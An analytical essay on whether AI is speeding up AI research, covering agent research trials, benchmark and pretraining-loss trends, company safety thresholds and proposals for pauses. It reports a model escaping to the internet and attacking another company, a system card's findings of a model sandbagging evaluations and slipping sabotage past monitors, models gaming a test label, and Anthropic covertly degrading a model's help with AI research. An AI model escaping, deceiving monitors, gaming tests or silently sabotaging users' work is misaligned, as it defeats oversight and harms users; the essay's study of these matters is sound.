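Most research has no score for an agent to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work.

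The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agent had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets it made up or picked by hand. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the work, it added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

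The agent spent less than half its budget in both cases, so a larger one probably wouldn't have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But anonymous review has problems too. In 2025, three papers by an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. When the organisers of a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, they found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted.

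Kirgis and colleagues class Anthropic's 97% experiment as a task with an automatic score, although Anthropic calls it open-ended. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents chose their own methods but could always see from the score whether a method was working. For the two rejected papers, the agent had to decide what would count as a good answer and did so badly.

The companies also report successes on real work. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol did this by itself from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI also credits Sol with making several efficiency improvements autonomously. These examples are more realistic than a contest, but companies choose which successes to announce. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 doesn't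 mention Sol's work on Luna.

### What companies could measure instead

In March 2026 Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track.

| Source | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks; scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly savings in the computation needed for a given result |
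| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; AI's part in major research decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of review; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company data | Number of researchers and how much their performance varies; how computing power is divided; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

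Several kinds of data would help settle the disagreements above. Records of how researchers spend their time would test Kwa's assumption about coding, which matters because the predictions in his table range from 17% to 83%. Comparing people, AI and mixed teams on the same task would show whether people still add something, which neither the expenditure horizon nor a staff poll can show. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces.

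Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. An average uplift of two could mean that both move twice as fast, or that capabilities research speeds up much more while safety research hardly speeds up. They think safety research may be harder to accelerate because progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide bad behaviour. The tests of AI working alone partly support this, since agents do much better when they have a score to improve. But Anthropic's 97% result came from a safety problem, so at least some safety research can be scored this way.

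Other measures concern oversight. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company could test how well its usual checks catch sabotage by instructing an AI system to corrupt experiments in a realistic copy of the company's research environment, then counting how often the checks detect the corruption. This would not show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without instructions.

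Some of the most useful data is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and that outside groups estimate what they can from public sources.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) criticises these proposals because many of the measures lag behind the automation they are meant to track, and none has a clear threshold for too much automation. The first criticism is fair for staff surveys and savings in computation, but less so for tests of what AI can do, which can give a warning before companies hand the work over to AI.

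The second question is harder to answer, because the same uplift can be safe at one company and dangerous at another. A fourfold uplift may be manageable if people still understand and check the results, while even a twofold uplift may not be if nobody reads what the agents produce. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous combinations, such as AI taking a larger part in major decisions while the number of defects in its work rises.

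## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

Uplift measures effort, which can rise without better models arriving any sooner. To learn whether progress has sped up, researchers also have to measure output, meaning how capable each new model is and how long it took to arrive.

Faster output alone wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because over the same years AI companies also bought far more chips, hired more staff and changed how they train models. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress therefore requires overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that AI, rather than growth in chips or other inputs, be a plausible cause of the change.

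### The capabilities index

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI dates the change to April and estimates that the pace increased by 90%. The faster pace continued into 2026. The best score rose about 14 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of roughly 15 points a year.

Progress could have been that fast without AIs doing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points. At that rate, a 15-point gain corresponds to a tenfold increase in computation. Genewein and colleagues reached about the same yearly increase by multiplying the ordinary trends in chips, investment and algorithms. AI may have helped to keep the algorithm trend going, but the index can't show whether it did.

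Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity, to the early part of four data series and checked how well each predicted later models. Three series had sped up: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score from several mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so it is unclear from these data whether the pace is still increasing.

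Companies built reasoning models by using much more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation for each answer, changes they made within a few months. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have done much of that research, so in this case the pace of progress roughly doubled for reasons other than AI's help.

The fourth series, based on a test called WeirdML, did not speed up. The test gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not prepared them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three series that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in other work may have sped up less. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that much of the improvement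 on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that are more expensive to run.

### The length of tasks

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. A later post on LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for newer models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's January 2026 revision gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024. The later estimates all show a steeper trend, but the size of the change depends heavily on where the analyst starts the new trend.

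The tasks limit what the trend can show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, to be fair to both people and AI, whereas most real work relies on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. *My picture of the present in AI* describes the older version of the benchmark as mostly saturated for horizons at 50% reliability, because newer models have become too good for its tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

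Data from inside the companies suggest that useful work may have sped up less than benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own work, at 80% reliability, with horizons estimated from the models' scores on the capabilities index. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Naam disputes the extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, so the comparison is a better argument against extending the trend than against the trend itself.

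### Counting discoveries

Discoveries can be used to measure output without relying on benchmarks. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such records can predate language models, which gives a baseline. A new proof also counts whether or not a company trained its model for that kind of problem.

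But a rise in discoveries could come from wider use of AI without any change in how fast AI improves. Even a fixed model such as Mythos Preview could keep finding new software flaws for months. Of the three fields, algorithms are the most relevant, because better algorithms can go into the next model. METR has also sorted the improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun by whether people or agents made them. This is closer to the evidence needed, although a list of records leaves out failed attempts, so it's unclear how much effort each success took.

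### What pretraining loss measures

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, presents OpenAI's record of how well its models do this. Pachocki argues that most other AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data, and that progress in prediction is therefore key to understanding progress in AI.

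The measure is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

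If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69, and at 25% the loss is 1.39. The tester averages the loss over every token in a text that the model did not see in training. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's test, the same as if it had given every correct token a probability of about 40%.

### How METR calculated the sevenfold figure

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit left out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had included in its chart.

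According to these lines, loss fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three or four years before it. A year at the new rate raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 17%, compared with about 2% at the old rate.

An apparent speed-up is surprising because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computation removes a constant fraction of the avoidable loss, which is the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Suppose a model has 0.40 of avoidable loss and each tenfold increase removes a quarter of it. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.10, the next by 0.075 and the one after that by 0.056. If computation grows at a steady rate, loss should therefore fall more and more slowly. If loss appears to fall faster instead, then computation is growing much faster, the algorithms or data have improved,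 or something is wrong with the measurement.

Nobody knows how to convert loss into ability, so the sevenfold ratio does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the early rate, because that rate is close to zero. If the true early rate were 0.03 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about five, and if it were 0.015, about ten.

The early rate is low partly because OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, a larger model released more than a year earlier. Some of the fall after February therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level the company had already reached.

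### What else could have lowered the loss

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation for the apparent speed-up that doesn't depend on AI contributing to the research. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used chips that it hadn't been able to use well before. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for a new training run, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

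gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems right for the break itself. If a backlog of human research caused most of it, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki's own forecast also puts the largest effect of AI in the future, since he thinks it could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

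Better data could have contributed too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new recipes may be to make large training runs possible at all. In OpenAI's case, the test text is code, so training on more code could lower this loss without an equal gain in other areas. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training data among the dull choices that improve pretraining.

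The measurement could also explain part of the pattern. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some early progress and make the later acceleration look larger. The change came too early to create the 2026 break by itself. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

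### Kaplan on algorithms and computing power

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) cautions that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company tests on its own data. He also objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. His comparison uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

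| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. So capability can rise quickly while loss barely changes, as happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and a sudden fall in loss doesn't necessarily bring an equally sudden gain in capability.

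Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a model with about 560 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, by the 6ND formula. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have typically been too high.

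If so, larger training runs are a poor explanation for Anthropic's recent gains. More chips could still explain them, because researchers use chips to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Pachocki has written that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to it. Kaplan's account also doesn't show whether people or AI found the better algorithms. It does make the higher estimates of algorithmic efficiency more plausible. Higher efficiency would bring the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues calculate closer to the threshold, unless research effort has grown just as fast.

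### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to connect faster progress to AI. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast.

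The main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speedup of only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

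METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders can therefore partly check whether progress accelerated, but can hardly check METR's claim about the cause.

The public data also fit a different explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, and the industry did not speed up fourfold. Anthropic might simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. This explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR partly agrees on that point. Whether it also explains why the pace has lasted is harder to test, because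 METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump with no change of pace, though public models alone would be consistent with one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) got a good fit from a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

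The exact figure matters because Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

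A doubling would also mean that AI helps researchers more than the surveys from early 2026 suggested. If software accounts for 60% of progress and training computation keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2). Under Cotra's formula, which is close to Greenblatt's, labour then has to rise by 2.7 squared, or about sevenfold. She thinks the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold today, because the easy improvements are also running out faster.

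### Data that would separate AI's contribution

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. If the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, the improvement would have come only from more computation. If they fell below it, OpenAI would have found better algorithms or data. It could then separate the effect of algorithms from that of data by repeating Patel and Han's experiment at a larger scale with its own recipes and datasets.

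None of this would separate AI's work from people's. For that, a company would have to record who proposed and tested each improvement in a new model, and when. gw's explanation implies that many of the improvements behind OpenAI's fall in loss date from 2024 and 2025, before agents could do much research. If it turned out that agents had found most of them recently, AI would be the better explanation. Companies would also need to publish the figures on staff and research computing that Chan and colleagues propose, so that others could allow for growth in both.

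More time would also help, because a new training method should speed up each company once, when it adopts the method, while help from AI should speed up every company that has good agents, after about one training cycle, and by more as the agents improve. Anthropic already has much of the relevant data, since it showed METR its figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used for each. Kaplan proposes tracking both overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research, and sharing data with OpenAI and other companies.

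## Whether slower progress or a ban on self-improvement would lower the risk

AI companies might be able to use shared data to decide when to slow down, but not to determine whether slowing down would make anyone safer. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a version of this question in 2008. Hanson thought technology advances mostly through many small innovations that spread between firms, so no single AI project would get far enough ahead to take over the world.

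Christiano took a similar view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He called a take-off slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years, so this is slow only compared with a leap that takes weeks. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, somebody will probably build one that is almost as good, and it will already have changed the world. A one-year lead might still be decisive in that world, but he thought it would be about as hard to get as a 30-year lead in building aeroplanes.

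If progress is gradual, weaker systems should fail in ways that people can survive and learn from. Rivals with similar systems can keep one another in check, and governments have time to write rules. But Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* mainly forecast the pace of progress, and a year later he described how people could lose control even if the change took several years.

### Early failures as warnings

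In July 2026 OpenAI had the kind of failure this argument relies on. One of its models exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, got onto the open internet and attacked another company (Hugging Face), according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI responded to the warning by putting its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also made its monitoring much stricter. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they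 can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, and a company in a faster race might not have been willing to devote that much to it.

Even so, people disagreed about whether the incident was High or Critical, the two main risk levels in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Wildeford thought the attack looked Critical and that OpenAI should explain if it wasn't. Fortune reported that it might fall short of Critical if that level requires a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

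Other failures may give no warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The evasion happened mostly under instruction, so the drop in flags is probably a real improvement, but a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

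OpenAI has caught some problems only by reading transcripts. In one biology test, it didn't tell the models how many of five proteins were correct answers. Some early versions worked out the number from a label in the test software that included "single_true". If less of the models' reasoning is visible, mistakes like this will be harder to find, however slowly the models improve.

Slower progress also gives people more time to become dependent on AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. After five years of that, a company might have few staff left who could do the work. Governments would have more time to write rules, but also to hand their own work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people lose influence doesn't require the process to be fast.

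### How quickly abilities spread

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring, and nobody can recall it. These models therefore show how quickly abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. In December 2026 Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

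Other estimates vary. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, so open models may be partly tuned to the public tests. It also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, finds that it was widest, at almost ten months, only a month earlier. A single release can apparently change the estimate a lot.

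A lag of a few months supports Hanson's view because it suggests that no company can easily keep a large lead. This is only partly reassuring, since companies have stronger models they haven't released, and the lag behind those is longer.

The same short lag makes misuse harder to prevent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 attacked the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A company that restricts a powerful model to defenders may therefore give them only a short head start. The three-month lag is only about as long as maintainers usually get to fix a reported flaw.

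A slowdown would lengthen this head start if everyone slowed down, but shorten it if only the closed companies did. Suppose closed models gain 24 points a year on Epoch AI's index and open ones follow eight points behind, a lag of four months. If everyone slows to half speed, the lag doubles to eight months. If only the closed companies slow to half speed, the open models catch up after eight months. The developers of open models might slow down too if they rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, but this can't be counted on.

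### Thresholds for AI research

The main AI companies require extra safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, rather than banning self-improvement. They set separate thresholds for AI research, for biological and chemical weapons and, at some companies, for cyberattacks.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) had two thresholds for AI research: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up the scaling of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it completely rewrote the policy. The new threshold is a doubling of overall AI progress, and Anthropic clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it.

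Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend on what a model could help someone do. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

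OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High level, and also during development if it reaches the Critical level. For AI research, the 2025 version defined High as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. The table summarises the Critical levels and OpenAI's ratings of two recent models.

| Category | What counts as Critical | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
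|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | Helping an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without people | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Working as a superhuman research scientist, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Below High | High |

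EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the November ratings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the High tier for self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also had two separate thresholds for AI research. A model would reach one if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

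A cybersecurity threshold is easier to test than one for AI research, because a company can ask a model to attack something. OpenAI had Astra try to break into a widely used browser while experts watched but didn't help. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. AI research has no test this direct. One of the tests OpenAI uses instead consists of 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was still below the level OpenAI associates with High. Anthropic's threshold is AI doubling the pace of progress, which the company may not be able to detect until some time afterward.

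*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that no outside organisation tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although several tested its skills in biology and cybersecurity. The GPT-6 Astra card likewise includes outside tests of those skills, by SecureBio and Irregular, but only OpenAI's own tests of self-improvement. The lack of outside testing matters because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic has at least let METR investigate, though with heavy redactions.

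A threshold also doesn't necessarily stop a company from releasing a model. Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it after deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. That may have been the right decision, but the company was judging its own product. OpenAI (2026) also says that some of its safety practices go beyond current legal requirements, so it could drop them without breaking the law.

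### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to slow AI-assisted research more directly, but only outside the company. It made Claude Fable 5 less helpful with developing frontier language models, including building systems for large training runs and designing AI chips. Its reason, according to the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), was that recent models can accelerate their own development. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and the company wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

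Anthropic had planned to apply the limits without telling users, by changing their prompts or adjusting the model itself. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Secret limits would also make research less reliable, because someone whose experiment failed couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or the limits had made the model's answers worse.

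Anthropic apologised within days and made the limits visible. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users can see when this happens. The limits remain, though Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, wanted the company to drop them.

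Willison also quoted a different objection from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Howard argued that Anthropic had the best model and kept using it for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over everyone else. He would rather open up AI research than slow it down. But he said a company that wants a slowdown should do the opposite of what Anthropic did, and stop using its own best model to develop AI while letting everyone else use it. The frontier would then, by his account, not advance by definition.

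That last step is wrong because the frontier would keep moving, though perhaps more slowly and with power shared more evenly. If the second-best company used the leader's model to build a better one, it would become the leader and have to stop using its new model, but its rivals could use that model to build one that is better still. Howard's main complaint is much harder to answer, because the limits applied to Anthropic's customers while Claude was doing more and more of Anthropic's own research.

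### A slowdown that rivals could check

The week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

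Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports some reasons for scepticism about Anthropic's warning. The company had filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing a week earlier, and some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to create excitement. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its promise not to train any new system without being sure beforehand that its safeguards would be good enough. Kaplan said then that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on.

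Anthropic would also benefit from a pause that kept the companies in their current order, since it was at or near the top. That is a reason to let somebody else set the terms of a pause, but it doesn't make a verified pause a bad idea. Kaplan's argument against stopping alone is reasonable but limited. By Anthropic's account, a pause by one company could begin immediately but would mainly change which company leads. However, OpenAI's partial pause shows that a company with a safety problem of its own to fix can at least slow down for some weeks without waiting for its rivals.

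Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The chips and electricity it uses have many other purposes. A company that secretly continued while the others stopped could also take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, as evidence that verification can work. But it notes that such arrangements took decades to build, and doesn't think the world has that long.

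Inspectors could look for very large training runs, but a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A ban on automated AI research would be even harder to check, because an AI agent that improves a training method and one that fixes an ordinary program both write code and use the same kinds of chips. Inspectors would have to read the agents' work or rely on the company's description of it.

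The effect of a ban would also depend on its wording. If it covered only systems that change their own weights, companies could carry on almost as they do now, because they use one model to help build another. If it covered all AI-assisted research, they would have to give up the tools that write most of their code. A ban on AI research done without human involvement would fall between the two, but a company could get around it by having someone approve proposals without understanding them.

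### What each rule would change

The table assumes that everyone obeys the rule, which is generous.

| Rule | Removes | Delays | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system may change its own weights or training | An AI that redesigns itself | Very little else | Takeover by copies, misuse, coups, gradual loss of influence, and stronger successors built with AI's help |
| No AI research without people | Successors that AI builds alone | Dangers that need much more capable models | Dangers from existing models, and from successors that people help to build |
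| Safeguards at the weapons and cyberattack thresholds | None completely | Misuse by the public, until similar open models appear | Coups by people with privileged access, and gradual loss of influence |
| Limits on customers' use of AI to develop AI | None | Competitors' successors, slightly | The developer's own successors, and all dangers from existing models |
| A verified slowdown at the frontier | None | Every danger that needs a more capable model | Misuse of existing models, and gradual loss of influence |

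Some of these rules could make it easier for a small group to seize power through exclusive access to the best AI. Such a group would need a large lead, and limits on customers could widen a company's lead because they slow its competitors but not the company itself. The effect is probably small, since the limits affect only 0.03% of traffic. A ban on research done without people would reduce the danger by making it harder for the leader to turn a few months' advantage into an overwhelming one.

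A slowdown would most reduce the risk of takeover by copies, because it would keep models' capabilities limited for longer, and those limits are METR's main reason for reassurance. The extra time would help most with problems that researchers can study on existing models, such as how to monitor a model that hides its reasoning. A slowdown would do little to prevent a military coup that needs only AI as good as ordinary soldiers and officials, if models can already do those jobs, and it would not stop companies from replacing staff with the models they already have.

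A pause could also increase the risk later if it stopped training but not the production of chips. If computing power kept growing 3.75-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and investment imply, companies would have about 14 times as much after two years. They could then run 14 times as many copies of an old model even before the pause ended, and train a far larger model as soon as it did. Investors would probably buy fewer chips during a pause, so the increase might be much smaller. But a sudden jump at the end would remove part of the safety benefit of slow progress, because there would be no slightly weaker systems to learn from. A pause would therefore need either a limit on chips as well or a gradual restart, with tests before each increase in model size.
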